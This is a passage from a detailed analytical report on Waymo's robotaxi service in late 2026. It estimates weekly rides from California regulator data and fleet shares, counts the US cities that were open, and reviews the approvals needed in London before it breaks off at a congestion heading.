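The next figure came from a Waymo spokesperson, who said on 17 November that the company was giving "over half a million trips each week". A day later, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributed the same number to the company and applied it to surface streets. Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides in every market on 11 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It is unclear whether the company recounted after the suspension or repeated an older number. As of early December, this is the latest known figure from Waymo, and it gives only a minimum.

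It is hard to infer Waymo's ride numbers from Alphabet's accounts, which group Waymo with other businesses, including internet services, in a division called Other Bets. Hong reported that the division's revenue was $372 million in the third quarter, only 8% more than a year earlier. Sacra estimated Waymo's revenue in February at $355 million a year, or about $89 million a quarter, which is about 24% of the division's third-quarter revenue. Because Waymo's share is that small, a fall in revenue elsewhere in the division could hide a large rise in fares.

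### What the California data count

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes quarterly data on the robotaxi services it licenses. The data cover completed driverless rides, miles driven with and without a passenger, and the number of times remote staff helped a car. The public version omits the number of trips in each census tract, so it doesn't show which neighborhoods the rides served.

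These completed rides could include free ones, whereas Waymo's target counts only paid rides. The difference should be small, since Waymo charges the public in California. For California, the CPUC data are better evidence than Waymo's announcements because they cover every week of the quarter, while the announcements give a round number for an unspecified week.

Hubbard (2026) analyzed the third-quarter data for the newsletter The Driverless Digest in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using totals from the website Robotaxi Tracker. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, its highest monthly total in the state. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or 357,000 a week, and 50% more than in September 2025.

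The rest of the quarter was weaker. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California from July to September, 3% fewer than in the previous three months.

| Period | California rides per week |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 238,000 |
| April 2026 | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | about 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | about 288,000 |
| September 2026 | about 357,000 |

San Diego, where Waymo opened on 1 September, accounts for very little of the September record. Waymo had only a few dozen cars there. Even if those cars had been as busy as its others in California, they would have given 2% or 3% of the month's rides.

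### Was growth in California slowing?

The Driverless Digest had been following this question since the spring. Its first analysis found that growth in California slowed during the first quarter of 2026. In a second article, Matthew Raifman agreed that growth was slowing but argued that weak demand did not fully explain it. A third article found that weekly rides fell in May and June, and suggested that a pause in freeway service might be responsible. It proposed checking the next set of data to see whether the number of rides recovered and whether trips got longer again.

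Weekly rides rose 24% between the July–August average and September, after Waymo began to reopen freeways at the end of July. The average trip with a passenger aboard grew from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. Hubbard points out that trips were longer than in May even though freeways were only partly open, so other changes probably contributed, such as a larger service area or more airport trips.

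The freeway pause explains the fall in rides between April and June well, but it explains the summer decline less completely. Waymo was already off the freeways throughout June, when it gave about 315,000 rides a week. The number fell another 9% in July and August, even though freeway service was starting to return, so something else must also have reduced rides. People may take fewer taxis in those months, but the previous summer can't be used to check this, because protests in Los Angeles depressed ridership until September 2025.

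Because of those protests, the annual comparison for the whole quarter also overstates growth. Third-quarter rides were 53% higher than a year earlier, but part of that increase comes from the unusually weak summer of 2025. The 50% rise from September 2025 to September 2026 is a fairer measure.

Even after the September rebound, California's weekly rate was only 8% higher than in April, or about 1.6% growth a month. Waymo needed about 9% a month nationally to reach its target, so by September nearly all the additional rides would have had to come from other states.

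### An estimate for the whole country

No other state's figures have been discussed publicly in comparable detail, so a national estimate has to start from California. One way to make it is to use the share of Waymo's cars that were there.

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a table of Waymo's fleet by city that Bloomberg published on 1 September. The table lists more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, or about 2,100 together. Outside California it lists more than 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin, 200 each in Atlanta and Miami, and 100 in Nashville. Dallas had 100, and Orlando and Houston had more than 50 each. The table gives only "dozens" for San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Assuming 25 cars in each of those four cities, the total is about 3,700.

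California therefore had about 57% of the fleet. If it also gave 57% of the rides, the national total in September was:

357,000 ÷ (2,100 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 630,000 rides a week

The fleet numbers are rough, but the estimate is not very sensitive to them. Herger puts the total fleet at 3,800 or more, which would raise the estimate to about 646,000 rides a week. Moving San Diego's few dozen cars into the California group would lower it slightly.

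The estimate depends much more on the assumption that cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, which each gave about 24 rides a day. The next table shows how the estimate changes if they weren't, using 1,600 cars outside the state.

| How busy the other cars were, compared with California's | Rides per week outside California | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Half as busy | 136,000 | 493,000 |
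| Two thirds | 181,000 | 538,000 |
| Three quarters | 204,000 | 561,000 |
| Equally busy | 272,000 | 629,000 |
| A quarter busier | 340,000 | 697,000 |
| 2.4 times as busy | 643,000 | 1 million |

The top row is inconsistent with Waymo's own statements, unless ridership was lower in September than in both April and November. The bottom row is impossible in practice, because each car outside California would have had to give about 57 rides a day, more than it could fit into 24 hours at normal trip lengths.

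The other cars were probably less busy. Dallas was invitation-only until August, and Denver and Tampa opened on the day Bloomberg published its table. Cars were also spread more thinly in some places, and a thinly spread fleet spends more of its time driving to passengers. Phoenix had roughly 1.4 cars per square mile of service area, compared with about 3.6 around San Francisco and 7.5 in Los Angeles.

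However, the newest cities had too few cars to change the total much. About 1,200 of the 1,600 cars outside California were in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, which had all opened by January. If those cars were as busy as California's and the remaining 400 only half as busy, the national total would still be about 595,000 rides a week.

A second method doesn't use the fleet figures. In April, Waymo was giving 330,400 rides a week in California and had just passed 500,000 nationally, so California accounted for at most about two thirds of the total. If the share was the same in September, the national total was at least 540,000. Waymo opened several cities outside California in between, so the state's share probably fell, which would make the national total higher.

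The two methods together give a range of 540,000 to 630,000 rides a week. The upper end is the better estimate if cars in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami were about as busy as those in California, and the lower end is better if they were much less busy.

Herger mistakes California's rides for the San Francisco Bay Area's in reaching a much higher estimate of around 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, which would put Waymo very close to its target. The calculation uses 1.4 million monthly rides for the Bay Area alone, but that was the monthly average for all of California in the second quarter. Herger also assumes that just under a third of the fleet provided those rides, when more than half did. Using California's share of the fleet, the same method gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or 570,000 a week.

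### Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger

Waymo drove much more in California over the summer without giving more rides. Its cars covered 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second and nearly double the total a year earlier. Of those miles, 47.9% were empty, up from 41.1%. The second-quarter totals below are calculated from Hubbard's percentages.

| California | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
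|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million | −3% |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million | +4% |
| Empty miles | 11.6 million | 16.0 million | +38% |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 | +22% |

The cars had no passenger for more than four fifths of the additional driving. The share of miles with a passenger fell to 52%, which undid about half of an earlier gain. According to Raifman's earlier analysis, that share had risen from 45% to around 58% as the service matured.

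Empty miles include driving to pick up a passenger and driving with no ride assigned. Miles with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter, faster than empty miles overall, so most of the increase probably came from them rather than from longer drives to pickups.

Hubbard offers three possible explanations and notes that they could all be true. One is that Waymo added cars faster than it gained riders. This fits July and August, when rides fell while the fleet kept growing. But the fleet was growing by only 2% or 3% a month, and a modest surplus of cars would not produce 50% more driving with no ride assigned unless Waymo kept its spare cars moving instead of parking them.

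Waymo may also have driven many miles in the third quarter with no ride assigned while preparing to open in new areas. In mid-August the CPUC approved a much larger operating area, and the third-quarter filing covers 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. In late October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was enlarging its service in Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area, as well as in Nashville and Orlando, all within a week.

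The remaining explanation is that Waymo's cars were badly distributed while freeways were only partly open. This may have added some empty driving, but it does not explain the change between the two quarters well, because the pause also covered about the last six weeks of the second quarter, when the empty share was much lower.

Preparation for new areas therefore looks like the largest cause, with weak summer demand also contributing. If so, the empty share should fall as people in the new areas start to take rides. But if Waymo has too many cars for its riders, the share will stay high or rise, and buying more cars will add fewer rides than the fleet arithmetic implies.

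Empty miles also use staff time. Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter, about 1,760 a day. There were about four stops for every 100 rides, which partly answers Senator Markey's question about how often the cars need help. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so stops rose with miles even though rides fell.

### Why miles are a poor measure of rides

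Waymo has published less about its rides since the spring, and some observers have turned to its mileage instead. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the company was adding about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, or a little under four million a week. FutureSearch gives 3.9 million miles a week for the second quarter and six million a week by 24 November, an increase of about 50%.

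If rides had grown in proportion, 500,000 a week in the spring would have become roughly 770,000 in November. That assumption is unreliable. In California, predicting third-quarter rides from the 18% rise in miles would have produced an estimate of nearly five million, about 22% more than Waymo gave.

The estimate also depends on the miles assumed per ride. In February Waymo drove about ten miles for every ride nationally, and at that ratio six million miles a week would mean 600,000 rides. At the 8.2 miles per ride that California recorded in the third quarter, the same mileage would mean about 730,000. Longer trips, testing and cars moving between neighborhoods all add miles without adding rides, and their share of the total can change quickly when a company is expanding. The mileage is good evidence that Waymo's operation was bigger in November than in the spring, but not of how many more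 people it was carrying.

### Forecasts for the end of the year

FutureSearch has published the most detailed outside forecast. It predicts the number of weekly rides that Waymo or Alphabet will report around the next earnings call, in early 2027, and accounts for events up to 25 November 2026.

FutureSearch's median forecast is 650,000 rides a week. FutureSearch puts the chance of a figure below 580,000 at 25%, above 780,000 at 25%, and above 880,000 at 10%, so it considers a report of one million very unlikely.

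Waymo's public ride figure was flat, but its mileage, fleet and number of cities had all grown since the spring. FutureSearch therefore concludes that Waymo was already giving 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week in November, which overlaps with the September estimate from California's data. FutureSearch allows for some growth in December as the Hyundai cars arrive, but limits its forecast because of the freeway suspension, two recalls and a brief storm closure in the Bay Area.

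The estimate of 650,000 weekly rides may be slightly too high. Much of the 50% rise in mileage may be empty driving, as it was in California. FutureSearch's figure of 16% for the fleet's growth since June is also too high, because the June count left out Waymo's new vans.

FutureSearch is also predicting the figure that will be announced, which may differ from the actual number of rides. Waymo usually gives round numbers, so it could report 640,000 rides as "over 600,000" or keep saying "over half a million". FutureSearch considers a new milestone highly likely, but Alphabet could leave the figure out again. A figure announced in late January might also describe a week in January, after the deadline for the target.

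Waymo would have had to grow by about 15% a month to reach one million weekly rides by the last week of December if it was giving 630,000 in mid-September, or about 20% a month if it was giving 540,000. Its rides in California rose by 24% in September, but that was a recovery from a weak summer, and the state lost its freeway service again in November. The CPUC's fourth-quarter data will show how much that reduced ridership. The data should appear around the end of February 2027 if the commission takes as long as it did with the third quarter.

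## In how many US cities could the public ride by late 2026?

As of early December 2026, the public could ride with Waymo in 15 US metropolitan areas. Anyone could hail a car in 13 of them, while Denver and Las Vegas apparently still required an invitation. Nine of the 15 opened after Waymo announced its city plan on 2 February. The latest known launch was in Las Vegas on 14 September.

The fleet and service-area figures below were reported by Bloomberg on 1 September, except the Las Vegas fleet figure, which is the number of vehicles Waymo started with there two weeks later.

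| Metropolitan area | First public riders | Open to everyone | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Before 2026 | By May 2023 | over 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Before 2026 | June 2024 (San Francisco) | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Before 2026 | November 2024 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Austin | 2025 | Yes, through Uber | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | Yes, through Uber | over 200 | over 100 |
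| Miami | January 2026 | April 2026 | over 200 | 100 |
| Orlando | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 | over 50 | 60 |
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | dozens | over 60 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | over 100 | 60 |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | dozens | 50 |
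| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | Not known to have opened | dozens | 60 |
| Las Vegas | 14 September 2026 | Not known to have opened | a few dozen | No figure |

### How long did each city stay invitation-only?

Waymo dropped the waiting lists for its oldest services well before 2026. Waymo (2023) wrote that anyone in the Phoenix area could hail a ride. The company removed its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024 (Waymo, 2024) and opened its Los Angeles service to everyone that November (Waymo, 2024).

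Waymo started service by invitation in all ten cities it opened in 2026. Nearly 10,000 Miami residents had signed up when it sent the first invitations there in January (Waymo, 2026). By April, more than 150,000 people from the Miami and Orlando interest lists had ridden, and Waymo opened both cities to everyone (Waymo, *Florida's New Way to Ride*, 2026). Nashville's first riders also came in April (Waymo, 2026), and service there opened to everyone on 25 June.

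The invitation-only stage lasted about two months in Orlando, more than five in Dallas, nearly six in Houston and over seven and a half in San Antonio, although it started on the same day in all four cities. Waymo had said in February that it would open the four to everyone later in the year, and it had done so 11 weeks before the year ended. In San Diego and Tampa, the invitation-only stage lasted only six weeks.

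Denver's opening seems to have been slower than those two. Waymo started there on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa, also with dozens of cars, but three months later it was apparently still admitting riders in batches. Waymo had not said how many people it would let in at first or when everyone could ride, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Local conditions, or Waymo's choices about where to send its cars, seem to affect the length of this stage at least as much as the company's experience does.

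Published descriptions often fail to distinguish the two stages. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* said "anyone can hail a ride" in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, although it also reported that Waymo would let people in gradually. On 8 July, Waymo also described a network of "over 10 cities" where people could simply download an app and hail a car. It served 11 metropolitan areas at the time, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still invitation-only, so only eight were open to the public.

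### Why do the published counts differ?

News reports and Waymo's own posts in 2026 give different totals, partly because Waymo kept adding cities. Waymo counted ten on 24 February, and Nashville became the 11th in April. Quartz (2026) still listed 11 in July, using a list from the Denver Gazette. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave the total as 14 on 1 September. Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later.

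Other differences come from how people group cities. In *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, Herger (2026) counted 15 fleets on the day Waymo counted 14. Herger explained in another article that day that the extra one was San José, which Waymo includes in the San Francisco Bay Area. That article also gives a total of 13 metropolitan areas just above a table with 14 rows, so the 13 is probably a mistake.

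As a result, "15 cities" could mean two things in September. Before Las Vegas opened, it meant Waymo's 14 areas plus San José. Afterward, it meant Waymo's own total, and counting San José separately gave 16. Waymo's method is better for judging its targets because the company was already counting the Bay Area as one place when it set them. Counting San José separately could also justify counting Scottsdale, Tempe and every other municipality inside a service area.

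### How unequal were the 15?

On 1 September Waymo had about 3,700 cars in 14 metropolitan areas, and 70% of them were in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The eight cities that had opened since February together had about 400 cars, or 11% of the fleet, assuming 25 cars in each city whose count was given only as "dozens".

A city with 25 cars counts the same toward Waymo's city total as one with 1,200, but it adds far fewer rides toward the weekly target. At 24 rides per car per day, roughly what Waymo's California cars averaged in September, 25 cars provide 4,200 rides a week. Waymo needed to add 600,000 weekly rides between February and December, which would have taken more than 140 launches of that size.

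The smaller fleets are also thinly spread. Even with 50 cars, Denver would have less than one per square mile, a much lower density than in San Francisco or Los Angeles. Once anyone can hail a car there, Waymo will have to add vehicles or let passengers wait longer.

Waymo started in Las Vegas in much the same way, with a few dozen Ojai vans, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* that the cars would first serve the area around the Strip, where the largest casinos are. Amazon's Zoox had begun charging for robotaxi rides in the city in August, before Waymo did.

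### How far did the service areas reach?

Waymo normally opens in a small part of a city and enlarges the area later. A company representative described this to The Colorado Sun (2026) as a "land and expand" strategy, which begins with about 50 square miles covering downtown and the surrounding neighborhoods. Houston started with roughly 25 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). The Houston service area had grown to 50 square miles by September.

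The representative also said that service areas "expand exponentially" over time, which overstates the growth in Phoenix. Waymo's area there nearly doubled in just over three years, from 180 square miles in May 2023 to 350 in August 2026. The description fits the Bay Area better, where Waymo grew from 55 square miles in and around San Francisco in August 2024 to more than 330 across the region two years later, including much of San José.

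In the spring of 2026 Waymo expanded its service areas in Miami, Austin, Atlanta, Houston and the Bay Area, partly to prepare for the soccer World Cup. Waymo said this would bring its coverage to more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities. About 60 of the new square miles were around San José, including Campbell and Cupertino, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo expands driverless service deeper into South Bay*. Plans for the East Bay, across the bay from San Francisco, were still unresolved.

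Bloomberg's September figures for the same 11 cities add up to about 1,430 square miles, so coverage there barely changed over the summer. Launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa added 160 square miles. At the end of October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in a single week across five areas it already served. Lambert reported that the Los Angeles service now ran down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance, and that San Diego's reached north to La Jolla. Coverage on Orlando's east side nearly doubled. Waymo then served at least 1,800 square miles in all, not counting Las Vegas.

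Expanding an existing service area benefits new riders in Torrance or La Jolla as much as a launch would, but it doesn't increase the number of cities. It is probably also cheaper for Waymo than a launch, since the company already has a depot and staff nearby.

In California, Waymo needs CPUC approval before it can carry paying passengers in a new area. The CPUC's mid-August approval covers 18 counties and let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter two new markets, Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The 18 counties are the outer limit of the approved area, and Waymo's actual service areas are much smaller.

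*Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported San Diego's final approval on 21 August, and the first invited riders traveled there only 11 days later. Sacramento had the same approval but is not known to have opened by early December. The CPUC was no longer holding up a launch there, so Waymo may not have finished testing, or it may have preferred to use its cars elsewhere.

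Waymo needs separate permission to serve airports. In August it took passengers to airports only in Phoenix, San Francisco and San José, The Colorado Sun reported. Denver's airport was still in talks with the company, which would have to get a permit and register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. Waymo added San Antonio's airport on 14 October, the day it opened its service in that city to everyone.

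### Which announced cities had not opened?

In February, when Waymo opened in four cities, Bloomberg named six more where it planned to begin service during 2026. Four of those six, Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas, had opened by early December, but Detroit and Washington had not. Tampa, which was not among the six, had also opened.

Detroit was much closer to opening than the other city. Waymo had begun driverless testing downtown by 6 October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). In Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas, Waymo took its first public riders eight to ten weeks after announcing that it was about to start driverless testing. At that pace, Detroit would open between the end of November and the middle of December. Dallas took about three months, which would put Detroit's opening in January.

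Waymo does not appear to have given a launch date for Detroit. When it announced the city in 2025, it said public rides would follow safety checks and regulatory approval, according to eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas*. Snow would make a launch in December or January harder, but Waymo has an engineering team in nearby Novi and has tested in Michigan's winters for years.

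Washington, D.C., let companies test self-driving cars with a person behind the wheel, but when Waymo made its plans, the city had no rules that would allow a commercial service without one. Lawmakers and the city's transportation department had to create those rules before Waymo could open there, so its planned 2026 launch date in Washington was much less certain than the ones for Nashville or Las Vegas.

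New York has a similar gap. Waymo's permit there covered only testing with a human operator, and state traffic law required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so city officials could not have authorized a robotaxi service by themselves. Waymo had not announced a 2026 launch in New York, so it did not miss a launch date there.

Elsewhere, Axios reported, city leaders in places including Boston and Seattle were proposing new ordinances that would ban autonomous vehicles. Much of the resistance comes from concern about jobs, which better safety figures would do little to ease. In research from the University of California, San Diego, cited by Axios, 85% of respondents said that driverless cars would put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work.

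Waymo's website names 30 American metropolitan areas in Waymo's *The driver that never gets tired, angry, or distracted*, twice as many as it served. Besides Detroit, Washington, New York, Boston, Seattle and Sacramento, the unopened half consists of:

- New Orleans and Minneapolis, which Waymo announced in November 2025 along with Tampa
- Chicago, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and St. Louis
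- Charlotte and Portland, Oregon

The list gives no opening dates and no reasons for the wait, and a city's place on it is a poor guide to when service will open. Tampa went from announcement to open service in 11 months, while New Orleans and Minneapolis had no public riders.

Ten of the 15 areas where people could ride were in California, Texas and Florida, and none was in the Midwest or the Northeast. Ten of the 15 areas that had not opened were in those two regions, counting Washington and Baltimore. Winter weather probably explains part of this, but Denver, which also has snowy winters, opened in September. Waymo also faces legal obstacles in Washington and New York that are unrelated to the weather.

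### What do Uber and Lyft do?

In some cities Waymo depends on another company to find passengers or look after its cars, and the arrangements differ by city (Fortune, 2025). Avis looks after the cars in Dallas, and Moove, an electric-vehicle fleet company, does so in Miami, while passengers in both cities book through Waymo. Uber and Lyft also bring in riders.

Uber's role is the largest. Anyone can ride in a Waymo car in Austin and Atlanta, but only by booking through the Uber app. The two cities together had about 500 cars in September, roughly one in seven of Waymo's fleet.

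Uber will lose that exclusive position in January 2028, when Waymo plans to let riders in both cities book through its own app, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*. Riders should still be able to book Waymo cars through Uber after that, for as long as the two companies' agreement lasts. Until 2028, Waymo cannot use its own app to raise demand in Austin and Atlanta, which have two of its six largest fleets.

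Waymo kept more control in Nashville. It announced the service in *Bringing fully autonomous rides to Nashville, in partnership with Lyft* (2025), with Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive managing the fleet. Passengers used Waymo's own app from the first day in April. The cars were added to the Lyft app in September, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. Lyft customers can decline a driverless car or opt out altogether.

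EVwire reported that both apps use a single fleet, so the same car can serve Waymo and Lyft customers. Flexdrive was due to open an 80,000-square-foot depot for the fleet in October, creating more than 70 full-time jobs. The Lyft app can keep Nashville's cars busier when few Waymo customers want rides, but at busy times Lyft and Waymo customers compete for the same hundred or so vehicles.

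## Did Waymo launch in London and Tokyo?

As of early December 2026, Waymo was not carrying the public in London or Tokyo. In London, it needs three approvals to carry passengers without a driver, and it is not known to have received any of them. It plans to open in Tokyo in 2027.

### When was London due to open?

Waymo announced its London service in October 2025, writing that it looked forward to serving the city's residents and visitors "next year" (Waymo, 2025). In late January 2026, the company said its cars would be fully operational in London by the end of the year if regulators agreed, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). The article also reported a mention of "Q4", the last three months of the year.

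Other reports gave an earlier date. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) said that Waymo's timetable had a pilot with passengers in April and commercial service in September. OnLondon's April article *'Robocars' will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* also said that commercial services could start "as soon as September" if the companies had their way.

The dates are compatible if September was the earliest Waymo thought possible and the end of the year was what it was willing to confirm. The end of the year is the fairer deadline because it matches the October announcement and the January statement, while Popa took the September timetable from a trade publication. Waymo did not open in September, but that alone did not break its promise of a service in 2026.

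The April pilot could not have been driverless, because companies could not apply for the necessary permit until the middle of May.

### What was Waymo doing on London's streets?

In January Waymo had about 24 cars in London. People drove all of them to map the streets and collect data, Coast FM reported. Waymo was to test its software with a safety driver next, the same order it had followed in Dallas.

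By the summer, Waymo was testing a "100-strong fleet" in London, according to the local news report *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) wrote that only a couple of dozen self-driving cars were on test there in October, still with safety drivers. Wolmar may have meant the cars on the road at one time, or used an older figure. If the higher number is right, Waymo had about as many cars in London as it had in Dallas in September, so a shortage of vehicles did not keep it from opening in London.

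Under a 2019 government code of practice, a company can test self-driving technology on any British road without a special permit if it obeys ordinary traffic laws and has someone ready to take control. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no power to approve or refuse the tests. Waymo could therefore put 100 test cars on the streets without getting any closer to permission for a driverless taxi service.

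### How does British law allow driverless taxis?

The main law is the Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in 2024. The government intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Once it is in force, one company will be responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. If nobody sits in the driver's seat, an operator, which may be the same company, will also have to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

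In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small passenger services before then. It brought forward the part of the Act that creates permits for automated passenger services (APS permits). Companies could apply from 15 May 2026, when the regulations took effect, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a senior official at the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles.

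The Act's system for authorizing vehicles is not ready, so the pilot scheme uses one from a 2018 law. The transport secretary keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some situations. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service in London must get its car onto that list, obtain an APS permit and have TfL's consent.

| Approval | Who decides | What the decision is about |
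|---|---|---|
| Vehicle listing | Vehicle Certification Agency, for the transport secretary | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally in the planned conditions |
| APS permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, for the transport secretary | Whether the company may carry passengers in it |
| Consent | TfL | Whether the proposed service is acceptable in London |

#### Vehicle listing

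The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the car and its software. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The company must support this claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and show that it can maintain the cars, protect them from hackers and respond to incidents. The agency can limit a listing to certain streets or weather conditions.

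The car will also normally need a vehicle special order, which exempts it from rules written for cars with drivers, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. Popa's account of the three approvals omits this order, but the agency considers it together with the listing, so it isn't really a fourth step.

The pilot scheme limits remote assistance to advice. Waymo's usual practice seems to comply, since its agents do not steer the cars. Its tool for prompting a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road is harder to describe as advice, and Waymo might have to change or omit it. Applicants must also say where their remote staff work, so if Waymo wanted agents in the Philippines to help cars in London, its application would have to say so.

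#### The permit

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) receives the permit application and consults the emergency services and any authorities responsible for roads that the service would substantially affect, which could include London boroughs. It must also consider how much the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. The DVSA can attach conditions to a permit and can suspend or withdraw it once the service starts.

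#### TfL's consent

The DVSA cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service unless the local taxi licensing authority consents, which in London means TfL. According to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), TfL has six weeks from the DVSA's request to respond, and can only consent or refuse. If it refuses and gives written reasons, the application ends, and the law provides no specific right of appeal. If it doesn't respond in time, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

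Once the six weeks have started, therefore, TfL can't block a service by doing nothing. But the DVSA sends its request only when it is satisfied that the application can go ahead. Before then, the company and TfL can negotiate for as long as they like, and the company can still change its plans. The six-week limit applies only to the last part of a process that could take many months.

TfL promised to publish its own guidance for applicants but had not given a date by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Popa reported that Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, said in July that she saw no need to hurry.

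### Which approvals did Waymo have?

Popa reported that neither Waymo nor any other operator in London had any approvals as of late August. On 15 October, Wright (2026) wrote in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the three prospective operators had yet formally applied to the DVSA. The three were Waymo, the British company Wayve with Uber, and Lyft's Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu. No application or approval since then is publicly known.

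By mid-October, companies had been able to apply for five months, so the delay came before the DVSA had anything to decide. The lack of guidance from TfL probably contributed, because a company that applies without it risks a refusal that ends its application. Government agencies also expect long discussions with a company before it applies, and Waymo may still have been gathering evidence from its tests. All three groups were at the same point, so a problem with Waymo's technology is probably not the main cause.

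Keir Starmer's government had been keen to see robotaxis in London quickly, but Andy Burnham's seemed uneasy about the pace, according to Wright.

### Why could Uber and Wayve start in September?

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, in what the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called the city's first self-driving taxi service. Every car has a trained driver in the driver's seat, so the service is not driverless.

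TfL licensed the companies' cars as private hire vehicles, the category for pre-booked taxis such as ordinary Ubers, rather than under the new permit scheme. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving.

Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). TfL already licenses private hire cars, so it could approve the trial without a vehicle listing or an automated passenger services (APS) permit.

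The private hire route gives a company experience with London passengers, but the company still has to pay a driver, whose wages are a large part of the cost of a taxi ride. It also still needs all three approvals to remove the driver. If Waymo had started a similar service, it could have carried paying passengers in London in 2026 without meeting its promise of driverless rides.

Freenow and Baidu were further behind. They began testing with safety operators in Brent, in northwest London, on 28 July and expected to carry members of the public in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). They did not say whether those rides would be driverless.

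### What did the London Assembly find?

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the Mayor, spent several months investigating robotaxis. Its Transport Committee reported in October that it was not persuaded London should welcome them. The committee cannot stop a service, but its recommendations were meant to shape the guidance Transport for London (TfL) was writing. Its chair, Caroline Russell, had already said in August that she would not expect TfL to consent to fully driverless operation "at this stage", TaxiPoint reported.

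Neither Waymo nor the government is known to have answered the report in detail, but both had earlier stated positions relevant to its main findings.

#### Safety

The committee found the companies' safety claims bold but uncertain, because the studies behind them took place in American cities and the results might not hold on London's complex roads. It also heard doubts about the claims from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there.

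Waymo says its cars are involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over the same distance, according to Popa. That figure does not address the committee's objection, because it comes from the same American experience. Londoners drive on the left, and many of the city's streets are old, narrow and crowded. But Waymo has carried passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas with quite different streets, which is some evidence that its software can adapt to a new place. Results from its supervised tests in London would be more useful to TfL than another American comparison.

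TfL doesn't have to judge how safely a car drives, because the two government agencies do that. But the Act gives TfL wide discretion over its reasons, so it could presumably still refuse if it found the safety evidence too weak.

#### Congestion

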